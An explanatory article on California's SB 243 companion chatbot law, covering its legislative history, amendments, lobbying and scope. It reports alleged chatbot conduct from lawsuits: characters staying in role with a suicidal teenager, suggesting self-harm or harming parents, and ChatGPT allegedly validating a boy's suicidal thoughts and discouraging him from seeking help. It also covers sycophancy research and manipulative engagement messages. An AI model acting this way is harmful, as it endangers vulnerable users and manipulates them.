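# California's SB 243: safeguards for companion chatbots

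## Companion chatbots and the deaths that prompted the bill

SB 243 is a California statute on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), places duties on the "operator", defined as anyone who offers such a chatbot service to people in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

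An operator must also tell users it knows to be under 18 that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit output. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

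SB 243 is in force as of December 2026, but Newsom signed a bill on 10 September 2026 that changes its rules for minors. That bill, Adam's Law, replaces them with a much larger set, most of which applies from 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

### How a companion chatbot works

Every current companion chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers make one by giving a neural network, a set of adjustable numerical connections, long stretches of text with the next fragment missing. The network predicts the fragment, and training adjusts the connections when the prediction is wrong. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including one side of a conversation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, describes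 this process and adds that such a model has no built-in check on whether its sentences are true.

A companion product adds a persona and a memory. The persona is a name, a face, a personality and often a life story, which the user picks from a menu or writes. On Character.AI, one of the largest of these services, users have made millions of characters, some of them imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists. Extra control usually costs money. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts typical fees at $10 to $20 a month and notes that Replika, another companion app, charges for relationship types such as "partner" or "spouse". The software draws on earlier chats when it writes replies, so the character seems to know the user. Some apps also send a message such as "I miss you" when a user has gone quiet.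 The committee's staff regarded such messages as emotional manipulation when the user is lonely.

Training can also lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. After the text-prediction stage, developers tune the model to make answers that people rate highly more likely, and people tend to like answers that take their side. The best measurement in the committee's 2026 analysis comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. It found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct by users 49% more often than answers from a crowd of human respondents. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and more certain that they were right. Users also trusted such models more and wanted to use them more, which gives companies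 a commercial reason to leave the sycophancy in place.

That study came out after SB 243 had passed, so in 2025 the Assembly committee had mostly examples to rely on. In one research test, a chatbot urged an invented user who was trying to give up methamphetamine to take some to get through his working week. OpenAI also withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because ChatGPT had become too flattering; it had congratulated one user who reported stopping medication. Neither example involved a companion app. Applying them to a chatbot that plays a devoted friend and remembers a teenager's troubles requires an inference, though not a large one.

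Many users benefit from companion chatbots. The 2026 analysis quotes research by Fraser and colleagues, who list comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement among the benefits, and who find that companions often exist alongside human relationships without replacing them. They also report that users generally know, when they think about it, that no person is there, but feel attached anyway. This suggests that the notices SB 243 partly relies on may not prevent attachment.

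### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Character.AI, Replika and a smaller rival, Nomi, sell companionship. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose assistants, which their makers offer for writing, coding, homework and much else. The two kinds of product differ mainly in marketing and persona. Many assistants also write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and a user can ask one to play a character. The Assembly committee cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after setting it up as a boyfriend. It also cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the small subset who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less social contact.

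### How many teenagers use them

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. How many use one for company is much harder to say, because the surveys ask different things.

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) provides the newest figures. It was published on 27 October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an offshoot of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported SB 243 at its first hearing. In a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 77% of teenagers had used an AI "chatbot or companion" in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. This category includes asking ChatGPT a trivia question as well as having a romance on Character.AI. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". This could mean that they see chatbots more as tools than as friends, but the institute also suggests that they may feel ambivalent about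 their use.

Narrower questions produce smaller numbers:

- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 1,032 who used AI, 37% had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems": 29% of those aged 9 to 12, and 48% at 16 and 17. About 13% did so weekly or more often.
- McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a national sample aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. As RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) summarises the result, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", up from 13.1% a year earlier.
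- Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) drew on 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom Pew polled in September and October 2025. Sixteen per cent had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Between about an eighth and two-fifths of teenagers have talked to a chatbot about their feelings, depending on the survey question. In the March 2026 survey, only 5% of children would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go to a chatbot first. The survey's list of AI types had no category for companion apps, so it provides little information about Character.AI in particular.

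In July 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The survey covered 1,060 teenagers and, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", a definition that included ChatGPT and Claude. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi cautioned, in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, that the result may be too high if respondents counted any chatbot. The survey also found that 33% had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which is probably the more useful figure.

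These surveys cannot show whether this use causes harm. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students in schools enrolled in its own programmes, so its sample is not national. Students who used AI while in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. JED's research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that the data do not show whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed students seek out chatbots. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks both may be true, based on preliminary evidence.

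### The cases behind the bill

In early 2025, legislators had two lawsuits against Character.AI but none of these surveys. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the first legislative analysis of SB 243, dated 8 April, uses both lawsuits to argue that the danger was more than hypothetical. Committee staff took their accounts of the cases from press reports, which drew on the families' allegations and on saved chats, and no court had tested the evidence.

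Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Orlando that October, and in May 2025 a judge let the case proceed. The complaint alleges that over several months he grew isolated while having highly sexualised conversations with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that he spoke openly to it about suicide. In messages that the committee reproduced, the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself, but it also said it would die if it lost him. In their last exchange, he wrote of coming home to it and it urged him to. None of these replies drops the role-play or points him to a crisis line, and SB 243's suicide protocol is meant to fill that gap.

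The Texas case involves no death. The boy, whom the reports call J.F., was 17 and autistic. His parents allege that within six months he began to harm himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family. His mother searched his phone and found chats with several Character.AI characters. One had allegedly raised self-harm as a way of coping with sadness. Another, told that his parents limited his screen time, replied that "they didn't deserve to have kids", and one suggested that killing them could be an acceptable response. By July 2025 Transparency Coalition.AI, a group supporting the bill, was writing of a teenager "trying to kill his parents", but neither committee's account of the case describes such an attempt.

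There had been other deaths. A Belgian father of two took his own life after long exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza, which his widow said had encouraged him. The story became public in March 2023. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of using Character.AI, but her family's suit did not make the news until September 2025, when the bill was close to becoming law. By then the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, had also become public.

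Senator Steve Padilla of San Diego, the bill's author, centred his case on the Florida death. He told the committees in a statement that it had become "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children", and he called companion chatbots "uniquely addictive". The two lawsuits support the claim about danger better than the claim about addiction. If the saved messages are genuine, they show that a widely used product could answer a suicidal child in character and do nothing more, which is reason enough to require a crisis referral. A handful of cases cannot show whether companion chatbots are more addictive than other things teenagers do on their phones, because that would take evidence about whole populations.

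### Why the 2018 bot law did not apply

California already had a law on bots that pass for people, SB 1001, enacted in 2018 and codified at sections 17940 and following of the Business and Professions Code. It defines a bot as an automated online account designed to mimic or behave like the account of a person. The law forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also aim to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction or to influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

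The statute barely applies to the conduct alleged in Florida and Texas, because the characters were not selling anything in those conversations and no election was at stake. It might apply in the narrow case of a companion that poses as human to sell a subscription, but neither family's story, as the committee told it, depends on a boy mistaking software for a person. Even a companion covered by the statute would need only a label identifying it as software. The statute does not restrict what a chatbot may say to a child who mentions suicide.

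Newer California laws on children's online services also offered little help with companion chatbots. SB 976 of 2024 restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as selections of media that users generate or share. That definition poorly fits replies written by a model. The Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 covers services that children are likely to use, but the Senate committee noted in April 2025 that both laws were subject to court injunctions.

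An industry coalition led by the trade association TechNet nonetheless relied on the 2018 law, arguing in July 2025 that California "already protects against deceptive bots" and that general-purpose assistants did not need another disclosure rule. The Assembly committee's staff answered that deception was only part of the problem and that the bill was also meant to address emotional entanglement. On the facts alleged in the two lawsuits, the staff's argument was stronger.

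## How the bill was narrowed between January and October 2025

Senator Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, and legislators amended it five times before passing it in September. The spring amendments mostly broadened it. The last set, dated 4 September, removed or weakened several of its main duties, and groups on both sides changed their positions. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) collects every version of the text and the dated record of each vote.

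### The drafts from January to July

The first draft was mainly about children. It covered any "user-created character" that could hold an open-ended conversation and seemed to have its own personality, which described Character.AI well. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop these characters from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the service more. The draft also required periodic reminders that the chatbot was not human, regular third-party audits, and a warning to minors and their parents that chatbots might not suit some minors. It did not include a suicide protocol or a right to sue.

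Operators would also have had to send the State Department of Health Care Services four figures each year: how often they had detected suicidal thoughts in minors, how many times those minors had attempted suicide, how many had died by suicide, and how often a chatbot had raised the subject. Padilla dropped the counts of attempts and deaths in the first amendments, on 24 March, possibly because operators can search what people type but usually cannot find out what they do after closing the app. The same amendments added the suicide protocol and the private right of action, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

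Four days later he amended the bill again. The new text used the term "companion chatbot" and the core definition that is still in the law. It extended the ban on unpredictable rewards from minors to all users, and it specified that the notice must appear at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. Because these duties now covered everyone, an operator could comply without knowing any user's age.

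Two smaller rounds of amendments followed advice from committee staff. The California Legislature's April analysis noted that the bill did not require the health department to do anything with the reports, and suggested that auditors be independent. On 21 April Padilla amended the bill to send the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention instead and require it to publish the data. On 3 July he added requirements for independent auditors and a public summary of their findings.

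The bill advanced easily in this form. The Senate passed it 28-5 on 3 June, and two Assembly committees approved the July text by 11-1 and 9-1. Outside opposition came mostly from business groups. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis of the July text, quotes TechNet's coalition as arguing that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, also testified against the bill and warned on 8 July that it could cover tools for tutoring, mock interviews or customer service (CCIA, 2025). The customer service example was weak because, since March, the bill had excluded bots used only for customer service.

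### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025, while SB 243 was still in its first committees. His death became widely known only in late August, when *The New York Times* reported the case and his parents sued OpenAI.

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a rival chatbot bill, summarises the family's allegations that, over several months, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family, gave him extensive advice on methods and helped him draft a note to his parents. In the last exchange the analysis reproduces, ChatGPT answered a practical question about the method and told him it knew what he was asking. No court had ruled on the allegations when the legislature voted on SB 243.

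The Florida and Texas lawsuits were about Character.AI, but Raine had used a general-purpose assistant. TechNet's coalition had told legislators that general-purpose assistants "simply don't present the same risk" as a realistic companion character. If the family's account is accurate, that argument is hard to defend.

In a letter to fellow legislators about the case on 27 August, Padilla argued that OpenAI's own safety rules had failed to prevent such tragedies while the company was seeking more young users (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Letter to Colleague SB 243*, 2025). He mentioned the ChatGPT licences given to 500,000 students and faculty at a 23-campus university, and concluded that "Big Tech is not capable of policing itself". Eight days later, the Assembly adopted amendments that gave the companies much more discretion.

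### The amendments of 4 September

The table compares the July text with the one that became law.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Text after 4 September | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both, for all users | No provision | Cut |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Any user, but only if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with a break reminder every three hours | Narrowed |
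| Suicide protocol | Protocol for addressing suicidal thoughts, including a crisis referral | Protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a crisis referral | Kept, reworded |
| Sexually explicit output | No provision | Reasonable measures, for known minors | Added |
| Annual report | Counts of detected suicidal ideation and of times the chatbot raised the subject | Count of crisis referrals, plus a description of protocols, from July 2027 | Narrowed and delayed |
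| Audits | Regular, independent, with a public summary | No provision | Cut |
| Excluded products | Customer service bots | Also certain business tools, video game bots and smart speakers | Widened |
| Warning that companions may not suit some minors | Required | Required | Kept |
| Right to sue | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | The same | Kept |

Legislators cut the first of these provisions, which was the bill's only direct limit on addictive design. Padilla continued to call companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" in his statement to legislators, but the only remaining rule about heavy use was the break reminder for known minors. The deleted ban would have been difficult to apply because almost any useful or entertaining reply encourages a person to come back, and the text included no test for distinguishing manipulation from a good answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,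 a digital rights group, had also objected to the ban on free speech grounds.

A legal concern plausibly explains the change to the annual counts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories of speech such as hate speech. The California Legislature's analysis of 15 July warned that counting users' statements about suicide might raise the same problem, and noted that Padilla was interested in narrowing the duty. Under the new text, operators count crisis referrals, which are their own acts. The new text drops the count of how often a chatbot raised suicide first, which would have been more useful for judging the product.

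Legal risk explains the other cuts less well. According to the same analysis, the notices were likely to survive a challenge, and it raised no constitutional objection to the audits. But the TechNet coalition had complained about both. The California Legislature's updated September analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), no longer quotes the section of the coalition's letter on notices, reports and audits. It still quotes the objections to the definition and to the right to sue, including the complaint that a company could be liable if a glitch made it miss a three-hour notice. The amendments deleted the audits without adding a substitute. Staff described the audits in the September analysis as "replaced" by self-reporting, but the July text had already required operators to report every year.

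The amendments also restored distinctions based on the user's age. Under the July text, an adult and a 13-year-old would have received the same notices. After 4 September, the recurring notice, the break reminder and the new rule on sexual content applied only to users the operator knew were minors.

### Who changed sides

Sacha Haworth, in *SB 243* (2025), a letter to Padilla dated 7 September, withdrew the support of Tech Oversight California, a group that campaigns for regulation of technology companies. She gave four reasons:

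- The amendments cut back the notices, set "the lowest possible bar" on sexual content, and protected minors only where the operator had actual knowledge of their age, which she said companies could easily ignore.
- They exempted video games, where she said chatbots were already causing problems for children, and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa devices.
- They removed the independent audits.
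- They postponed reporting to July 2027.

Haworth argued that the result would give parents "a false sense of protection" and set a bad precedent for other states. Her points about audits and actual knowledge are strong, because without an auditor, outsiders can do little to check what an operator knows or does. Her complaint about the sexual content rule is weaker, because the July text had no such rule at all, though the new one may be undemanding. She also feared that the amendments could limit "pathways to redress". The right to sue did not change, but an injured person now had fewer duties to sue over. She later called the bill "worse than doing nothing", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*.

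The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents more than 5,000 doctors, also withdrew its support. Its earlier letter of support had focused on banning unpredictable rewards, which it linked to compulsive use, but the September text no longer contained that ban. In a new letter, which Lima-Strong (2025) obtained for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, the branch warned that the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless legislators restored key protections, including the audits. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, also dropped its support.

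Common Sense Media, one of the bill's earliest backers, made the same move. It had endorsed the first draft on 3 February for its transparency rules, its limits on engagement tactics harmful to minors and its reports of harm (Common Sense Media, 2025). By September legislators had deleted the limits on engagement tactics and reduced the other two. The organisation was also the sponsor of the rival bill, AB 1064, which its founder, Jim Steyer, described to Lima-Strong as "the bill that matters".

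The bill kept some support. The state's psychiatric association, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy were still on the official list of supporters on 10 September, and Transparency Coalition.AI welcomed the law when Newsom signed it.

CCIA moved in the other direction, from opposition toward support. In *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration*, published on 9 September 2025, its policy manager Aodhan Downey said SB 243 would create a safer environment for children without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The legislature still listed CCIA as an opponent the next day, but CalMatters reported at the signing that it had ended up supporting the bill. The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, also praised the bill.

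Lima-Strong reported that several industry groups that had opposed both bills came to back SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, particularly after winning concessions. But TechNet said it still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It warned that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies could not easily absorb.

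The industry groups generally spent more on lobbying. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying, and CCIA, another industry group, reported $60,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These totals cover all the bills each group worked on, so they don't show how much any group spent on SB 243. They also leave out the third quarter, when lobbying on the two chatbot bills probably peaked.

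Some of the arguments made that week concerned provisions that had already been removed. On 9 September, CCIA described SB 243 as banning addictive rewards, although the Assembly had struck that ban five days earlier. In letters cited in the California Legislature's final analysis, the psychiatrists praised a requirement to report suicidal ideation among minors and the Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked the reward ban, though the bill no longer contained either provision.

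### Padilla's case for the final text, and the votes

Padilla defended the amended bill as the version that could become law. He told Lima-Strong that he would want "the strongest possible protections", but that there would be none without the legislature's votes and the governor's signature. He wanted rules that companies could follow and that would start in January. He said legislators had "missed a window" to regulate social media when it was new, and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. On the Senate floor he called the safeguards a "bedrock for further regulation".

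The voting record suggests the governor was a bigger obstacle than the legislature. The Senate had already passed the bill 28-5 with the reward ban, the audits and the universal notices included, and no committee had come close to rejecting it. Newsom was less predictable, having vetoed SB 1047, the state's most ambitious AI safety bill, in 2024. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the recent amendments to SB 243 were made in consultation with the governor's office, and Padilla confirmed that he was working with it "very collaboratively". Newsom's office declined to comment, so it is unclear which changes it asked for or whether Newsom would have vetoed the July text.

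The Assembly passed the amended bill on 10 September by 59 votes to 1, with 20 members not voting. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, and it agreed to them 33-3 on 11 September. That was five more votes in favour and two fewer against than in June.

Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. Megan Garcia, who had testified for it at several hearings, said in the announcement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The enacted text requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide content, but it does not guarantee that every protocol will work.

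### AB 1064 and Newsom's veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, began as a much broader bill. Its spring version would have created a standards board to sort AI products for children by risk. The July version also limited training AI systems on data from children under 13, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. Senate amendments narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. Bauer-Kahan said public anger over the reported deaths then helped carry it through the legislature.

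The final version prohibited an operator from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
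- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

SB 243 mostly requires procedures and notices, and an operator that has them complies even if a conversation goes wrong. Under AB 1064, compliance would have depended on what the product could do. AB 1064 was also stricter on age, since from 2027 an operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. An operator could not have avoided this duty by not asking users their age.

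The dispute was largely about the words "not foreseeably capable". A large language model can produce almost any text, so no developer can promise that it will never produce a particular kind. A coalition led by CCIA argued that operators would therefore have to exclude minors altogether. It said that ordinary advice on healthy eating, for example, could count as encouragement if the user had an undisclosed eating disorder. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wanted to know whether Santa Claus was real, since the bill would penalise putting a child's beliefs ahead of the facts. On 19 September, CCIA asked Newsom to veto the bill (CCIA, 2025).

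The coalition's argument omits an important limit in AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a chatbot met the definition only if it simulated a sustained relationship by doing three things together: remembering the user's details to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator could apparently have offered minors an assistant with one of those features switched off, so the bill's text did not require a total ban. A ban was still a possible result. The definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used, according to the analysis, and a cautious company facing private lawsuits might have preferred to keep minors out.

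Legislators treated the two bills as compatible and passed both. AB 1064 passed the Senate 31-6 and won its final Assembly vote 60-8. Padilla voted for it, and Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 243. Newsom could have signed both, but he vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October, hours after signing SB 243, as Newsday (2025) reported.

His veto message called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" and supported its aim. His main objection was that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, which they cannot do if the law keeps them away from it. He also pointed to SB 243 as a response to the same dangers, but he overstated its requirements. He wrote that it requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material. The text requires only reasonable measures, when the operator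 knows a user is a minor, to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026, building on SB 243. He did not say what would satisfy him, and his office did not answer when Axios asked (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan said she was open to talks about a bill that would make AI for children "safe by design". Common Sense Media blamed the technology lobby for the veto and said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* that it would start strengthening the bill that autumn.

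### Whether SB 243 was the first law of its kind

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a companion chatbot measure in May 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 243. The New York measure passed as part of the state budget, which helps explain why it attracted less attention. Senator Steve Padilla's office still announced SB 243 as "the first-of-its-kind in the nation", and Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it the first law in the country to set guard rails in this area.

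Lima-Strong describes New York's rules as similar to California's, and Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* says that SB 243 mirrors the New York measure. New York requires operators to have a safety protocol for users who discuss suicide, such as directing them to crisis services, and to notify users that they are interacting with AI. California legislators knew about the New York law, since AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from it. Some child safety advocates consider New York's law more protective than SB 243.

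Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as one of the first few companion chatbot laws and the first with protections tailored to minors. Those protections did not reach their final form in the bill until 4 September.

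## Which chatbots the law covers and which it excludes

SB 243 applies to any chatbot that meets the definition in section 22601 of California's Business and Professions Code, unless one of three exclusions applies. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker calls it or sells it for. The law therefore clearly covers companion apps such as Character.AI, and probably ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants.

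### The definition

The California Legislature defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that meets three conditions:

- It has a natural language interface, which means that people can type or speak to it in ordinary sentences.
- It gives "adaptive, human-like responses" to what the user enters.
- It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

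Older kinds of chatbot do not meet all of these conditions. A bot that offers a menu of buttons has no natural language interface, and a bot that matches keywords to prewritten answers is hard to call adaptive. Any chatbot that runs on a large language model meets the first two conditions, so whether the law covers a current product usually depends on its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

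SB 243 does not define "social needs". In July 2025 TechNet's coalition asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would meet them. Assembly committee staff replied in the California Legislature's analysis of 8 July that the term comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. There it means the need to belong, which people usually satisfy through friendship, romance and family. On that reading, a chatbot that can act as a friend or partner meets social needs, and an interview tool normally does not. This limit is sensible, but it is not in the statute, and a court could decide that ordinary friendly conversation also meets a social need.

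The coalition also asked whether a model that can draw on earlier chats is "able to sustain a relationship". The staff thought so, because remembering past conversations is basic to how relationships develop. The statute doesn't mention memory. It is also unclear whether the statute requires the ability to sustain a relationship, since the words "including by" often introduce examples. Lawyers have read the passage differently. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) treats the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims joins human-like features and lasting relationships with "or" in its summary, which implies that either could be enough. The difference would matter for a chatbot that convincingly acts like a friend but forgets the user when the conversation ends.

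The word "capable" makes the definition broad. According to Eichen and Leong, a system that wasn't built for companionship can still qualify if it can provide companionship when a user asks. A chatbot that qualifies counts as a companion chatbot for all its users, including someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet. Bass, Berry & Sims expects a growing share of chatbots to meet the definition as AI improves, which would extend the law's reach without an amendment.

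SB 243 probably still covers a chatbot if its operator switches off its memory for some users. Adam's Law, which uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, requires operators to disable memory by default for children, according to the text published by GovBuddy. If disabling memory took a chatbot outside the definition, an operator could escape the rest of Adam's Law by obeying this one rule.

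### Who counts as an operator

An operator is a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A platform is any service that lets users engage with companion chatbots. An operator does not need to be based in California or to have built the model.

Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a business is an operator if it deploys a companion chatbot that another company developed. If a wellness company launches a companion under its own brand using a model it rents from OpenAI, the wellness company is the operator because it offers the service to users. OpenAI's position is less clear, since it supplies the model to a business and doesn't deal directly with the users. OpenAI would be the operator of ChatGPT because it offers that service itself. Someone who only writes a character on Character.AI is probably not an operator, because Character.AI provides the platform.

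A business that rents its chatbot may need the supplier's help to comply with SB 243. The business must publish details of its suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report how many crisis referrals it made, but the supplier may control the safety software and the conversation records. Bass, Berry & Sims advises these businesses to revise their contracts to require the supplier to comply with the law and to let the business monitor conversations and examine the safety protocols.

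### The three exclusions

In September 2025, the legislature added the exclusions for games and speakers and widened an existing one for customer service. A chatbot that doesn't meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot is not covered, even if no exclusion applies to it.

#### Business tools

This exclusion covers a bot "used only for" one or more of these purposes:

- customer service
- running the business's own operations
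- "productivity and analysis related to source information"
- research for use inside the organisation
- technical assistance

The phrase about source information is obscure. It plausibly describes tools that summarise or analyse documents.

The exclusion depends heavily on the word "only". *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe) reads it as "solely", so a bot mainly for customer service would not be excluded if it also had another use. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* (VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, 2025) gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. It takes bookings, which is customer service, but it also has a chatty personality, remembers returning guests and tries to keep them talking so that they spend more. The lawyers doubt that customer service is still its only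 purpose. They have similar doubts about shopping assistants that remember a customer's preferences and bank chatbots that help customers manage stress.

Even if the businesses in these examples lost the exclusion, SB 243 would not necessarily apply. The concierge would still have to be capable of meeting a guest's social needs. If a court followed the committee staff's reading, a cheerful manner and a record of the guest's last stay would probably not be enough. A bank chatbot that offers regular emotional support is more likely to be covered.

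The statute also leaves open whose use determines whether a bot is used only for customer service. A retailer might provide a bot only to handle refunds, while a customer talks to it every night about his divorce. VonCannon and colleagues suggest that companies limit what their bots can do or document that customer service is the primary purpose. Limiting the bot is safer, because documenting its primary purpose does not prove that it has no other.

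#### Video game characters

The law excludes a bot that is a feature of a video game if it replies only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects.

These conditions are strict. A character in a story about depression might fail them even if it talks only about the game, because it can discuss mental health. If a studio uses a large language model, players may also find ways around the model's restrictions. A character with a fixed script can meet the conditions much more easily.

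The conditions on the video game exclusion address much of Tech Oversight California's objection to it, because a game character that can discuss sex or self-harm with a child does not qualify.

#### Smart speakers

The law excludes a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant, but only if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

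Bass, Berry & Sims describes stand-alone voice devices as outside the law without mentioning these two conditions, which Levi and colleagues include. The condition about emotional responses could be hard to meet if a court read it literally, since even a good joke produces an emotional response. The legislature probably meant stronger responses, such as affection or distress, but it did not set a threshold.

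The exclusion may not remove many devices that the definition would otherwise cover. A speaker that sets timers and reads out the weather does not meet anyone's social needs, so the definition would not cover it even without the exclusion.

### How the law applies to six products

The table applies the definition and the exclusions to six kinds of product.

| Product | Meets the definition? | Qualifies for an exclusion? | Does SB 243 apply? |
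|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | No | Clearly yes |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably | No, if offered to the public for any task | Probably |
| Shop's help bot | Usually not | Yes, if used only for customer service | Clearly not, if it keeps to orders and returns |
| Game character that will talk about anything | Yes, if it can build a relationship with the player | No | Arguable; probably yes if it remembers the player |
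| Smart speaker running a language model | Probably, if it remembers the user | Doubtful | Arguable; probably yes if it remembers the user |
| School tutoring bot | Depends on its persona and limits | Probably not | Arguable |

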